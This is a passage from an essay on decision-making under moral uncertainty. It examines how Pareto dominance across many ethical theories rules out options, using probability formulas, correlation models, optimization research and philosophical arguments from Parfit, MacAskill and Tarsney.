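When only deterministic policies are allowed, a policy that maximizes a strictly positive weighting is still undominated, but an undominated policy may not maximize any weighting. White's third action, for example, always has a weighted total of 1 when the weights add up to 1, while the better of the other two actions totals at least 1.5. If the agent must stick to one action, the filter rule permits the third even though it doesn't maximize any linear weighting.

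Choosing a policy that does moderately well under every moral theory isn't necessarily a mistake, even when no weighting of the theories ranks it first. In the survey's example, a mining company can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, even if no set of mineral prices makes it the most valuable. A moral agent could similarly choose a policy because it partly satisfies each theory.

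Tchebycheff scalarization, a different kind of weighting, can select such policies. It starts from an ideal point, such as (3, 3) in White's example, multiplies each objective's shortfall from that point by a weight, and selects the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, it selects the third action, which falls short by 2 on each objective, while each of the other actions falls short by 3 on one objective. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* finds that this method can reach every undominated policy, whether or not the agent may randomize. So for a deterministic agent, "undominated" still means roughly "best under some weighting", if the weights can apply to shortfalls instead of scores.

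According to the survey, an algorithm has to compute a full Pareto set only when policies must be deterministic and the designers want to allow for nonlinear combinations of the objectives. Otherwise, it can compute a set of deterministic policies that contains a best one for every linear weighting, and mix these to obtain any other policies it needs.

### Dividing a budget

The filter rule may do little to narrow the choice once policies are adjustable. Suppose a council has a fixed sum to divide among m causes, and each theory values exactly one cause, scoring a division higher the more money that cause receives. If a division leaves money unspent, another division that gives the remainder to any of the causes dominates it. But if a division spends the whole sum, nothing dominates it, because the council can give more to one cause only by giving less to another, so the rule doesn't help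 the council decide how to split the money.

Every way of dividing the whole budget is undominated, whether there are two causes or twenty. On a fixed list of unrelated options, dominance weakens gradually as theories are added, but here a second theory is enough to stop it from ruling out any split. Adding more causes only increases the number of splits. If the council hands out its money as ten equal grants, it can spend the whole sum in 11 ways on two causes, 1,001 ways on five and 92,378 ways on ten.

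The permission rule does no better. If the default gives the whole sum to one cause, the council can't move a dollar of it, even if moving that dollar would be a large gain under each of nine other theories. If the default leaves some money unspent, the council may hand out the remainder but can't take back money already assigned to a cause.

Suppose each theory's score rises with the logarithm of the money its cause receives, so that each doubling is worth the same. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on three theories then make a split of 50%, 30% and 20% the best one. Each split in which every cause gets something is best under exactly one set of weights, so a council that chooses a split in dollars is still deciding how to weigh the theories, which it hoped to avoid by not setting credences and exchange rates. If the scores are instead proportional to the money, weights help even less, because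 the cause with the largest weight gets the whole budget, and equal weights leave every full division tied. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* makes a related criticism of linear weightings in general, that they sometimes give poor control over which undominated policy results.

The example is extreme because each theory assigns value to only one cause. But the same deadlock can arise over any limited resource, such as land or a doctor's time, when theories value its uses differently.

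### Small adjustments to an existing policy

Many agents start with one policy and look for small changes that improve it, without ever comparing whole policies. Suppose an agent can adjust its policy in N independent ways, like a machine with N dials. Each theory has a gradient, the direction in which a small adjustment raises that theory's score fastest. A small adjustment raises the score if it points less than 90 degrees from the gradient, and lowers it if it points more than 90 degrees away. The agent can improve its policy under every theory at once if some adjustment points less than 90 degrees from all m gradients.

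Wendel (1962), in *A Problem in Geometric Probability*, worked out how likely this is when the gradients are random. He was answering a question about points scattered on a sphere, namely how often they all lie in the same half of it, which is the same condition. The probability is

2^(−(m−1)) × [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, N−1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is also the chance of getting at most N − 1 heads in m − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

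The case of two dials and three theories shows where the formula comes from. Each possible adjustment can be drawn as an arrow from the centre of a circle. For each theory, a line through the centre at right angles to its gradient separates the adjustments that raise its score from those that lower it. Three such lines cut the circle into six sectors, each with a different combination of rises and falls, so six of the eight possible combinations occur. If each gradient is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, every combination has the same chance of occurring, so the chance that some adjustment raises all three scores is 6/8. The formula gives the same result, (1 + 2)/4 = 3/4. Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, set out this argument for any number of dimensions, using a count of regions that Schläfli had proved in the nineteenth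 century.

The table below gives the probabilities for ten dials. The last column gives the chance, 1/2^m, that one adjustment in a random direction raises all m scores.

| Theories (m) | Chance that some adjustment raises every score | Chance that a random adjustment does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 in 32 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 15 | 91% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 20 | 50% | 1 in 1 million |
| 30 | 3% | 1 in 1 billion |
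| 40 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 1 trillion |

With one dial, the agent can only turn it up or down, and the formula reduces to 1/2^(m−1), the chance that one of two fixed options dominates the other. With more dials, an improvement under every theory is far more likely than the count of undominated options suggests. Such an improvement is certain to exist as long as there are no more theories than dials, and the chance falls to one half only when there are twice as many theories as dials. For a policy with a million adjustable numbers, that would take two million unrelated theories.

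Shared improvements can be hard to find even when they exist. Cover and Efron also calculated what share of all possible directions they occupy in that case. With ten dials and twenty theories, the average is one in 524,288, so an agent that tries adjustments at random would need a very long time to hit one. An agent that can compute the gradients can instead use routine linear programming to find a direction within 90 degrees of all of them. As objectives are added, trial and error therefore becomes impractical long before shared improvements disappear, which affects how search algorithms perform.

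Schütze, Lara and Coello Coello (2011), in *On the influence of the number of objectives on the hardness*, argued on similar grounds that counts of undominated points can be misleading. They studied evolution strategies, algorithms that randomly change a population of candidate solutions and keep the better ones. Earlier work had mostly attributed the difficulty of problems with many objectives to the number of undominated candidates in the population. Schütze and colleagues proposed looking at the probability of improving the population, which depends partly on the size of the "descent cones", the sets of directions that improve every objective.

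The two measures can give opposite impressions of whether an agent can still improve its policies under every theory. If it compares ten unrelated policies under ten theories, each has about a 99% chance of being undominated by the other nine. But if each policy has ten dials and the gradients are random, the agent could adjust the dials of any of the ten to get a policy that isn't on the list and is better under all ten theories.

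Schütze and colleagues also conjectured that in a general class of test problems with a single peak, adding an objective makes the problem harder, but not by enough to matter in practice, and their experiments supported this. That seems to conflict with the last column of the table, where each new theory halves the chance of success. The gradients probably explain the difference. Suppose each theory has a best setting of all the dials and scores a policy by its closeness to that setting. If a policy is very far from all the best settings, the gradients point in nearly the same direction, and nearly half of all small adjustments raise every score, no matter how many theories there are. Once the policy is between the best settings, the gradients conflict and the shared improvements disappear. So the effect of an added objective depends on the objective and on the agent's starting point. Brockhoff,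 Friedrich and colleagues (2007), in *Do additional objectives make a problem harder?*, likewise found that an extra objective could either help or obstruct an algorithm, depending on the objective.

Random gradients are therefore a reasonable model only for a policy that nobody has yet tried to improve. The model fails badly for the council's budget once the whole sum is spent. With ten causes, there are nine independent ways to move money between them, and Wendel's formula would give a 511 in 512 chance that some transfer raises all ten scores. The true chance is zero, because every dollar one cause gains must come from another.

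In general, an agent that makes only unanimous improvements will eventually run out of them and stop. If it can mix policies, it won't stop at a dominated policy, because mixing a little of the dominating policy into its own would be a small improvement. If it can't, it may get stuck at a policy that no small adjustment improves, even though a very different policy dominates it. Either way, where it stops depends on where it started. Suppose a council has committed half its budget to either flood defences or housing and hasn't spent the rest. It will end up with at least half its budget in whichever cause it started with. Each step would be an improvement according to every theory, but the two starting points will lead to different results, neither of which dominates the other, unless the council happens to divide the money equally between the two causes both times.

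## How overlap between ethical theories slows the loss

Real ethical theories agree more often than theories that each value a different cause, which conflict over every dollar of a fully spent budget. They also agree more often than the theories behind the earlier random lists, whose rankings are unrelated. Because of this overlap, dominance can still rule out options after many more theories are added.

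### Twenty theories with something in common

Under each theory, the difference between two options, A and B, is A's score minus B's, so a positive difference means A scores higher under that theory. Suppose the differences are normally distributed around zero, with a correlation of 1/2 between every pair of theories. One way to generate such differences for m theories is to draw m + 1 independent numbers from the same normal distribution. The theories share one number, Z₀, and each theory has its own, Zᵢ, so its difference is Zᵢ − Z₀. The shared number contributes half the variance of each difference, which makes the correlation 1/2.

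A dominates B if every difference is positive, which happens when Z₀ is the smallest of the m + 1 numbers. Each number has the same chance of being the smallest, so the probability is 1/(m+1). B dominates A if Z₀ is the largest, which has the same probability. The chance that one option dominates the other is therefore

2/(m+1).

For twenty theories this is 9.5%, compared with about two in a million for independent theories. The argument does not depend on the shape of the normal distribution, so it holds whenever all m + 1 numbers are drawn from the same continuous distribution.

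Setting 2/(m+1) equal to the independent formula, 1/2^(k−1), gives k = log₂(m+1), the number of unrelated theories that would leave the same chance of one option dominating the other. Twenty theories with a correlation of 1/2 are thus equivalent to about 4.4 unrelated ones, and a hundred to about 6.7. Roughly doubling the number of correlated theories lowers the chance of dominance as much as adding one unrelated theory would.

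The difference is larger for long lists. Among 1,000 options there are 999,000 ordered pairs, so twenty theories with a correlation of 1/2 leave about 47,600 cases of dominance on average, while twenty independent theories leave about one. It would take roughly a million theories with a correlation of 1/2 to reduce the average to one. In most cases of dominance, however, the dominated option is one that does badly on whatever the theories share. The same options are therefore dominated many times, and far fewer drop out than the number of cases might suggest.

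### Stronger, weaker and negative correlation

For other correlations there is no equally simple formula, but the rate of decline is known. Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex*, needed the chance that many correlated normal variables are all positive, in order to find out where certain random polynomials reach their maxima. For a correlation r between 0 and 1, they prove that this chance falls roughly in proportion to

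m^(−(1−r)/r),

apart from factors that depend on the logarithm of m. The exponent is −1 when r is 1/2, −1/4 when r is 0.8 and −4 when r is 0.2. Once there are many theories, doubling their number therefore cuts the chance of dominance by about a half, a sixth and fifteen sixteenths respectively. With independent theories, adding just one theory halves it. *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation* (2026) derives the same exponent for a more general case, which covers pairs where each theory is more likely to favour one option than the other.

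The exact chance comes from an identity that Pinasco and colleagues take from earlier work by Steck. Once the shared part of the differences is fixed, the theories are independent, and each favours A with some probability q. All m of them favour A with probability q^m, and averaging this over the possible values of the shared part gives

E[Φ(Z√(r/(1−r)))^m],

where Z is a standard normal variable and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling the result, to allow for B dominating A, gives these chances that one of two options dominates the other:

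| Correlation (r) | 2 theories | 5 theories | 10 theories | 20 theories | 100 theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6.3% | 0.2% | 0.0002% | practically 0 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 15% | 3.7% | 0.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% | 18% | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 58% | 46% | 37% | 22% |

The column for two theories also shows how often any two of the theories rank a pair of options the same way. At a correlation of 1/2, they do so for two pairs in three, which is a fairly modest assumption for theories that started from many of the same moral convictions.

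Negative correlation between theories speeds up the loss. With three theories, the chance of dominance is 25% if they are independent, about 13% if the correlation is −0.25, and zero if it is −0.5. In the last case the three differences add up to zero, so a gain under one theory requires a loss under another, as with the fully spent budget. But many theories can't all be strongly opposed to one another. Verel, Liefooghe and colleagues (2012) point out in *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes* that if every pair of m theories has the same correlation, it can't be below −1/(m−1), which is about −0.05 for twenty theories. Some individual pairs can still be much more opposed, and if one theory reverses another's ranking, no option can dominate another.

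### Experiments with correlated objectives

Verel and colleagues tested the effect on NK-landscapes, the bit-string problems described earlier, but drew each bit's contributions to the different objectives from a distribution with a chosen correlation. Correlated contributions are like theories that partly agree about each decision within a policy. Each string had 18 bits, giving 262,144 options, and the team checked every option in 30 random problems per setting.

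When the objectives were in mild conflict, with a correlation of −0.2, going from two objectives to five raised the undominated share about a thousandfold, from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10. When they largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.9, the same change raised it only about tenfold, from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10,000. With five objectives, the undominated set shrank to 100 options or fewer only when the correlation was above 0.5.

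At the highest correlation, nearly all the undominated options were also best under some weighted sum, so allowing mixtures would have eliminated hardly any more. But the options weren't close to one another. With five positively correlated objectives, connecting all the undominated strings required steps that changed about a third of the bits. Agreement among theories may therefore leave an agent with a short list of policies that still require very different things. *On the structure of multiobjective combinatorial search space* extended this work, and Allmendinger and colleagues summarize its finding that the number of undominated options grows exponentially with the number of objectives and the degree of conflict between them.

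Correlation also affects how well an algorithm can search by dominance. Ishibuchi, Akedo and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Behavior of EMO Algorithms on Many-Objective Optimization Problems with Correlated Objectives*, using a knapsack problem in which the algorithm chooses among 500 items without exceeding two capacity limits. The original problem had two objectives with random values for each item. They added up to eight more objectives, which were either random or a mixture of 90% one of the first two and 10% random values.

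NSGA-II and SPEA2, two of the algorithms tested, keep a population of candidate solutions and favour those that no other candidate dominates. With four or more random objectives, almost the whole NSGA-II population became undominated within 100 generations, and its progress towards balanced solutions slowed. Adding near-copies of objectives had almost no effect on either algorithm, but MOEA/D, which searches under many different weightings instead of by dominance, did somewhat worse.

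Ishibuchi and colleagues also scored every run by the size of the region of outcomes that its solutions dominated, counting only the two original objectives. Adding eight random objectives reduced NSGA-II's score by 5.5%, while adding eight near-copies raised it by 0.8%. Both of these problems had ten objectives, so the number of objectives can't explain why NSGA-II's score fell in only one of them. MOEA/D still had the highest score in both the original problem and the one with near-copies.

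### Conflict, harmony and redundant objectives

A single correlation can hide where two theories agree and where they don't. *On the Evolutionary Optimisation of Many Conflicting Objectives* (Purshouse and Fleming, 2003) describes two objectives as in conflict when a change that improves one makes the other worse, and in harmony when it improves both. The same two objectives can have both relationships. In the flood example, utilitarianism and the rights-based theory conflict when comparing the levee with voluntary buyouts, but are in harmony when comparing the two buyout plans, since both prefer voluntary buyouts to buyouts with fines. *Identifying Correlations in Understanding and Solving Many-Objective Optimisation Problems* (Chugh, Gaspar-Cunha and colleagues) explains that Purshouse and Fleming treat independence as a third possibility, in which neither objective depends on the other.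 For example, an agent can pursue a duty to answer letters honestly separately from a duty to maintain a levee, as long as the two don't compete for time or money.

This use of "independent" differs from the statistical one in the earlier calculations. Two statistically independent theories conflict over half of all pairs of options. Dominance requires harmony, which Kendall's rank correlation measures directly, as the number of harmonious pairs minus the number of conflicting pairs, divided by the total. For utilitarianism and the rights-based theory, it is (1 − 2)/3, or −1/3. Pearson correlation, by contrast, depends on the sizes of the scores. Chugh and colleagues give an example of two objectives that conflict over every pair but have a Pearson correlation of −0.91 instead of −1, because their relationship is curved.

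If some objectives mostly rank options the same way, an algorithm may not need all of them. Brockhoff and Zitzler look for the smallest set of objectives that leaves every dominance relation unchanged. They also allow a tolerance, δ, which is how much the scores would have to shift for the smaller set to produce the same dominance relations as the full one. A designer can fix δ and look for the smallest set that stays within it, or fix the number of objectives and look for the set with the smallest δ. *Objective reduction in evolutionary multiobjective optimization* (2009) applies the method to a radar waveform design problem with nine objectives. The problem's inventor expected four pairs of them to be correlated.

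Deb, Saxena and colleagues use the correlations between objectives to decide which ones to keep. Their method finds the main axes along which the scores vary. On each axis, it keeps the objective that contributes most and every objective whose contribution has the opposite sign. It then looks for groups of strongly correlated objectives that have the same pattern of positive and negative correlations with the rest, since one member can represent the group.

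A morally uncertain agent should be more careful than an engineer about dropping objectives. A theory that agrees with another in 99 cases out of 100 is redundant by most statistical standards, but the agent may have included it because of the one case where they differ. Brockhoff and Zitzler's exact version avoids this problem only for the options already examined. With a positive δ, some losses are treated as too small to count even among those options. Using the same δ for welfare and for rights also requires a comparison between theories, which dominance was supposed to avoid.

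### How many theories there are in effect

Adding an exact duplicate of a theory never changes which options dominate others. If one option is at least as good as another under a theory, it is also at least as good under every copy of that theory. Listing utilitarianism twice therefore doesn't affect dominance, though it would give utilitarianism an extra vote in a simple poll of theories.

Adding a theory that nearly duplicates an existing one can break dominance wherever the existing theory's margin was small. Voluntary buyouts and buyouts with fines both scored 7 for fairness. Suppose the council adds a second fairness-based theory with the same scores, except that buyouts with fines get 7.1 because the fines make reluctant households carry more of the burden. Voluntary buyouts then no longer dominate buyouts with fines.

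These small departures add up. Two theories whose differences have a correlation of 0.99 still disagree on 4.5% of pairs of options. By the formula above, twenty such theories all agree on only 85% of pairs. An agent with twenty slightly different formulas for giving priority to the worse off therefore loses about 15% of the verdicts that any one of them would give, even if she considers no rival outlook.

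Hybrid theories cause much less of this loss. If A is at least as good as B for welfare and for fairness, it is at least as good under every theory that adds the two with positive weights. An agent whose list already includes pure welfare and pure fairness can therefore add any number of these hybrids without losing any verdicts of dominance. The same is true of a theory that forbids violating rights unless enough welfare is at stake, provided that her list already includes pure theories of welfare and of rights.

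This also explains how Ishibuchi and colleagues could construct more objectives from the original two with almost no effect on the share of options that were undominated. Some of the new objectives added 10% or 20% of one original objective to the other, which can never break dominance. Others subtracted that percentage, which can break dominance only if the dominating option gains at least five times as much on the subtracted objective as on the other.

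The loss of discriminating power therefore depends more on the number of extreme theories than on the number of named theories. Dominance can rank more options for an agent who rejects the extremes. Suppose she has no credence in pure welfare or pure fairness, only in compromises that give welfare between 40% and 60% of the weight. A plan that gains two points of welfare and loses one of fairness is better under all of them, since even under the compromise least favourable to it, the net gain is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. If she had even a little credence in pure fairness, the plan would no longer dominate, because it is worse under that theory.

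### Do ethical theories converge?

Derek Parfit made the best-known case for convergence in *On What Matters* (2011). He argued that the most defensible versions of Kantian ethics, rule consequentialism and T. M. Scanlon's contractualism support the same principles. On his Kantian view, everyone ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally will to be universal. According to Parfit, the only principles that pass this test are those whose general acceptance would make things go best, because everyone has strong impartial reasons to choose them and nobody has decisive reasons not to. Rule consequentialism recommends these same principles. Parfit argued that they also meet Scanlon's test, which is that no one could reasonably reject them.

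If Parfit is right, three columns of the agent's table are effectively one, so she loses nothing by keeping all three. But his argument depends on revised versions of the theories. An agent who has some credence in Kant's own view, or in an absolute ban on killing the innocent, needs a separate column for it. Act utilitarianism also needs its own column, because it judges each act by that act's results and can require someone to break the rule that would be best for everyone to accept.

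Critics also doubt that the three theories converge. The argument for convergence depends on the claim that nobody has decisive reasons to reject the principles that make things go best, but someone whom those principles would sacrifice for others might disagree. In a commentary published with Parfit's book, Susan Wolf objected that the traditions emphasize values that can conflict, such as autonomy and welfare, and that we shouldn't expect a single principle to reconcile them.

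A simpler reason to expect substantial agreement without full convergence is that philosophers test their theories against firm convictions and revise the ones that give shocking results. The resulting theories tend to agree about familiar cases, but that is little reason to expect agreement about unfamiliar ones, just as two curves fitted to the same points can separate quickly beyond them. Choices about future populations or digital minds are far from the cases that shaped most ethical theories.

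### What studies of moral judgment have measured

Estimating the correlation would require ranking the same options under each theory, checking that each ranking is faithful to its theory, and counting how often the rankings agree. Several recent studies come close to doing this, but none of those discussed here gives an estimate.

In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025), people judge the same scenarios on a six-point scale from a deontological (duty-based) and a utilitarian perspective. In one scenario, someone takes away their nephews' property. Both theories object to this, but for different reasons. The deontological objection is that the nephews didn't agree to it, and the utilitarian one is that it damages the relationship. However, the study's alignment measure compares language models' pooled judgments with people's,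 not one theory's judgments with the other's.

Language models could in principle apply many theories to thousands of cases, but *MoReBench* (2025) suggests that the models of that year did so unevenly. It told models to reason under each of five theories and graded the results. Scores averaged about 65% for both utilitarian and Kantian reasoning, but the weakest model scored only 27% on contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements between self-interested people, and another scored 28% on virtue ethics. A model that misapplies a theory may report agreement where there is none or miss real agreement. Newer models may be better, but anyone using them would still need to check.

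Training a model on one theory doesn't solve the problem. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) tested models trained on different outlooks, including consequentialism and deontology, on 100 statements typical of virtue ethics. Twelve of the thirteen models in the comparison agreed with at least 72% of the statements. This shows some overlap, but a consequentialist and a Kantian can both endorse a statement praising honesty and still disagree about whether to tell a particular lie.

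Different models may also resemble one another more than different theories do. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared the moral grounds that people and language models chose for their verdicts. Leading models agreed with one another more than the human annotators did. Models and people often gave the same verdict on different grounds, and the overlap was lowest for deontological principles, at 0.235 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dominance depends only on verdicts, so different grounds don't affect the result in the current case, but they make it riskier to assume that the same judges will agree about the next one.

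*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) gives some idea of how much people disagree about contested cases. Three annotators chose between two actions in each of 100 everyday dilemmas. For one set of decisions, each pair of annotators agreed in 65 to 68 of the dilemmas, which implies that all three agreed in about half. These rates nearly match what the model with a correlation of 1/2 gives for two and three theories. But the annotators were using their own judgment and may well have had more in common than a utilitarian and a Kantian do, so the match is weak evidence about theories.

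### Agreement where nobody needs advice

Even an accurate average rate of agreement between theories could be misleading. Suppose twenty theories all agree in 90% of choices and rank the options independently in the other 10%. Any two of them then agree 95% of the time. But in the 10% of choices where the theories rank independently, which is where the agent is most likely to want guidance, the chance that one of two options dominates the other is still two in a million.

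The model with a correlation of 1/2 has the same weakness in a less extreme form. Its 9.5% chance of dominance for twenty theories averages over pairs of options that differ a lot on what the theories share and pairs that hardly differ on it. If the shared number favours A by three standard deviations, A dominates B with probability 97%. At two standard deviations the probability is 63%, and at one it is 3%. If the shared number favours neither option, dominance depends only on the theories' own numbers, and the chance that either option dominates falls back to two in a million.

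Once a council has rejected the plans that every theory condemns, it will mostly be comparing plans of this last kind. Its staff may have used the overlap between the theories to cut the list from a thousand plans to ten. The correlation across the original thousand greatly overstates how much the theories agree about those ten, and the figures for independent theories may be more accurate.

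## Yes-or-no verdicts, silent theories and single dissenters

The calculations so far mostly assume that every theory ranks one of any two options above the other, but many ethical theories don't. Some only divide options into permitted and forbidden, so many pairs tie. Under others, certain options can't be compared at all. One option can still dominate another if they tie under some theories, but not if any theory makes them incomparable.

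### Theories that only permit or forbid

When each theory only permits or forbids options, A dominates B if every theory that permits B also permits A, and at least one theory permits A but forbids B. An option that every theory permits therefore dominates every option that at least one theory forbids, and ties with any others that every theory permits. So if any such option exists, the undominated options are exactly those that every theory permits.

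Suppose each of m theories independently permits a share p of the options. All m then permit a share p^m. If a council has 50 plans and each theory permits 80% of them, about five plans pass ten theories (50 × 0.8^10 = 5.4). With thirty theories, the expected number is 0.06, and there is a 94% chance that no plan passes them all. The change comes when the expected number, n × p^m, is about one, which happens at

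m = ln n / ln(1/p),

or 17.5 theories in this example.

The last column below comes from a formula that Jacobovic and Zuk give for yes-or-no scores.

| Theories (m) | Expected number of plans that every theory permits | Chance that there is at least one | Expected undominated share of 50 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | practically 100% | 80% |
| 5 | 16 | practically 100% | 33% |
| 10 | 5.4 | 99.7% | 11% |
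| 13 | 2.7 | 94% | 7% |
| 15 | 1.8 | 83% | 8% |
| 20 | 0.6 | 44% | 27% |
| 30 | 0.06 | 6% | 78% |
| 40 | 0.007 | 0.7% | 96% |

Up to about 13 theories, each added theory makes dominance rule out more plans, which never happens when scores don't tie. With one theory, 40 plans tie for first place, and each further theory breaks some of those ties by forbidding plans that the others permit. Eventually every plan is forbidden by at least one theory. Because different theories forbid different plans, dominance then becomes rare, as it does with finer scores.

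Both rules that rely on unanimity alone therefore work well with ten theories of this kind. The filter rule leaves about five plans, and the council can pick any of them because every theory permits them all. Under the permission rule, if at least one theory forbids the default, the council can almost always find a plan that dominates it.

The result depends heavily on how many plans each theory permits. Act utilitarianism permits only the plan with the best welfare results, usually just one of the 50. If it is one of the ten theories, the chance that at least one plan passes all ten drops from 99.7% to 13%, because that plan must also pass the other nine.

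Jacobovic and Zuk's theorem covers scores of any coarseness. For each option, it uses the negative logarithm of the share of options that score at least as high under one theory. The average of this quantity over all options is γ, and a typical option among n becomes undominated at about (ln n)/γ theories. If scores never tie, γ is 1, which gives the threshold of ln n for fine-grained scores. For yes-or-no verdicts, γ is p × ln(1/p), where p is the share of options a theory permits. This is never more than 1/e, or about 0.37, so theories that only permit or forbid raise the threshold by a factor of at least 2.7. For the council's 50 plans, it rises from about 4 theories to about 22. Plans that pass every theory run out earlier, at 17.5 theories, but a plan that several theories forbid may still be dominated by one that only some of those theories forbid.

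The theorem uses a stricter definition than the usual one. Jacobovic and Zuk call an option a "strong" maximum only if no other option is at least as good under every theory, so two options that tie under every theory disqualify each other. Under the usual definition, neither dominates the other and both may be undominated. With ten theories, fewer than 0.1% of the council's plans are strong maxima on average, although 11% are undominated. With twenty theories, few plans tie with another under every theory, and the figures are 26% and 27%. Jacobovic and Zuk leave the proof to later work, but their calculations suggest that the threshold is the same under both definitions. The usual definition makes more sense for choosing a plan, since it would be odd to reject five plans because every theory permits all of them.

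Adding options also has less effect with yes-or-no verdicts than with fine-grained scores. With ten theories that each permit 80% of the options, the undominated share settles at 10.7% as the number of options grows, instead of falling towards zero.

### Theories that rank two options as equal

In *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) gives an example in which two options tie under one moral theory, so their ranking depends on another. Jane can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto, and she would enjoy both equally. She is fairly confident that animal welfare has no moral value, in which case the dishes are equally good. But she also finds it plausible that animal welfare matters, in which case the risotto is better. The risotto therefore dominates the foie gras, however little credence she has in the second view.

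Jacob Ross used similar reasoning to argue that an agent can disregard any theory that ranks all options as equal. Even if she has 99.9% credence in it, the remaining 0.1% determines what she should do.

Indifference can make dominance much more common. Suppose each theory ties a pair of options with probability t, and is otherwise equally likely to favour either one. The chance that one of them dominates the other is then

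2 × [((1 + t)/2)^m − t^m].

With ten independent theories, the chance that one of two options Pareto-dominates the other is 0.2% if the theories never rate options as equal, 11% if each rates half of all pairs as equal, and 48% if each rates 80% of them as equal.

But Tarsney (2017) points out in *Rationality and Moral Risk* that any slight change in the reasons on either side destroys this equality. If Jane liked the foie gras a little more, she would have a reason to order it on the view that animals don't matter, and the risotto would no longer dominate.

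### Theories that call two options incomparable

Under some theories, certain pairs of options are incomparable, meaning that neither option is better and they aren't equally good. For example, there may be no fact about whether it is better to become an excellent clarinettist or an excellent philosopher. A dominating option must be at least as good under every theory, so if two options are incomparable under even one theory, neither dominates the other.

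The agent could ignore such a theory whenever it gives no ranking. Ross's argument against nihilism, the view that no option is better than any other or equal to it, relied on a rule of roughly this kind. It tells her to choose A over B if some theory ranks A higher and none ranks B higher. MacAskill shows that this rule can lead in a circle. In his example, a world government has three policies to choose from:

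| Policy | People and their wellbeing | Natural environment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion at level 4, 1 billion at level 2 | Moderate damage |
| B | 2 billion at level 2 | Preserved |
| C | 5 billion at level 2, 5 billion at level 1 | Preserved |

One theory ranks populations by average wellbeing, but only if they are the same size, so it ranks A above B and can't compare C with either. Another values average wellbeing and the environment but can't trade one off against the other, and it ranks B above C but makes no other comparison. A third values total wellbeing and equality, also without a trade-off, and its only ranking is C above A. No theory reverses another's ranking, so under Ross's rule the government should choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

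MacAskill therefore restricts the rule. The agent should choose A over B only if some theories rank A higher and all the others rank the two as equal. This avoids the circle, but it gives a lot of power to theories with gaps in their rankings. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) describes an agent with 99.99% credence in utilitarianism and 0.01% in a view on which one person's wellbeing can't be compared with another's. That view applies Pareto dominance to people, so one act is at least as good as another only if nobody is worse off under it. The agent can save a hundred lives or prevent a different person's headache. Each act is worse for someone than the other, so the view can't compare them, and saving the lives doesn't dominate preventing the headache.

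Incomparability also makes expected choiceworthiness undefined, because an average with one undefined term is itself undefined. MacAskill calls this "infectious incomparability". The agent could fill the gaps in a theory's ranking in every possible way and act only on conclusions that hold under all of them. That works fairly well for theories that only occasionally fail to compare options. But in the headache example, one way of filling the gap gives preventing the headache a value of a trillion and saving the hundred lives a value of one, so the agent still has no conclusion to act on.

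MacAskill's own solution is to deal with the gaps before combining the theories. The agent first works out what it would be rational to choose if she were certain of the incomplete theory. If that theory can't compare two options, either would be a rational choice, so in effect the theory permits both. The two options are then treated as tied under that theory, and saving the hundred lives now dominates preventing the headache.

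This solution also removes the circle among the policies if all three are available at once. Each policy is then ruled out by one theory and permitted by the other two, so none dominates another. The circle would return if the government chose between two policies at a time, but MacAskill accepts that such circles can arise across separate decisions.

Tarsney proposes a different way to stop nihilism from blocking dominance. Following a definition by John Broome, he counts two options as equal if neither is better than the other and both are better than, and worse than, the same options. If nothing is better than anything else, as nihilism holds, all options are equal. A theory that ranks A above B but can't compare C with either still blocks dominance between A and C. They aren't equal under the definition, since A is better than B and C isn't.

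A more extreme nihilism causes a further problem because it denies that an agent ever ought to do anything, including choose dominant options. An agent with 60% credence in this nihilism can consistently give at most 40% credence to the principle that she should choose dominant options. Tarsney thinks any solution must treat the principle as binding on her even if she doubts it.

### Theories that rank options in opposite orders

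If an agent considers both a theory and its exact reverse, one option can dominate another only if the theory ranks the two as equal. This holds however many other theories the agent considers and however strongly they agree. Plausible theories can be direct opposites on a particular question, even though nobody seriously proposes a complete reversal such as minimizing welfare.

Arguments for vegetarianism and against abortion show how easily this can happen. Ted Lockhart and others noted that eating meat might be seriously wrong, while eating vegetables seems certain to be permissible, so an agent who is unsure whether animals matter has a dominance argument for vegetarianism. Brian Weatherson, in a review of Lockhart's book, observed that "one rarely feels a twang of moral doubt when eating tofu curry". The argument against abortion has the same structure, because abortion might violate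 a right to life, while giving the child up for adoption seems morally safe. Lockhart concluded that if the argument is sound, people deciding whether to have an abortion don't need philosophers to settle most of their debate about it.

These arguments depend on scoring the options only as permitted or forbidden. If animals don't matter, eating meat and eating vegetables are both permissible, so they tie. But someone who enjoys meat then has a small reason to eat it, and a theory that counts all reasons ranks meat higher. The burden of continuing an unwanted pregnancy is a much larger reason to have an abortion. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that the dominance form of the argument "will almost never apply", and Tarsney makes the same objection. The agent could count only moral reasons, on the grounds that they always override personal ones. But Tarsney points out that this claim is disputed,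 and that the agent should have some credence in theories that reject it.

Even if the agent counts only moral reasons, some theories oppose vegetarianism. Buying meat leads farmers to raise more animals, and MacAskill and colleagues suggest that some of these, such as cows and sheep, have moderately happy lives. According to total utilitarianism, which counts each additional happy life as a benefit, it may be wrong not to buy their meat. MacAskill and colleagues lay out the choice roughly like this:

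| Choice | Animals matter, and eating them is wrong | Animals matter, and more happy lives are better | Animals don't matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat meat | Seriously wrong | Permissible | Permissible |
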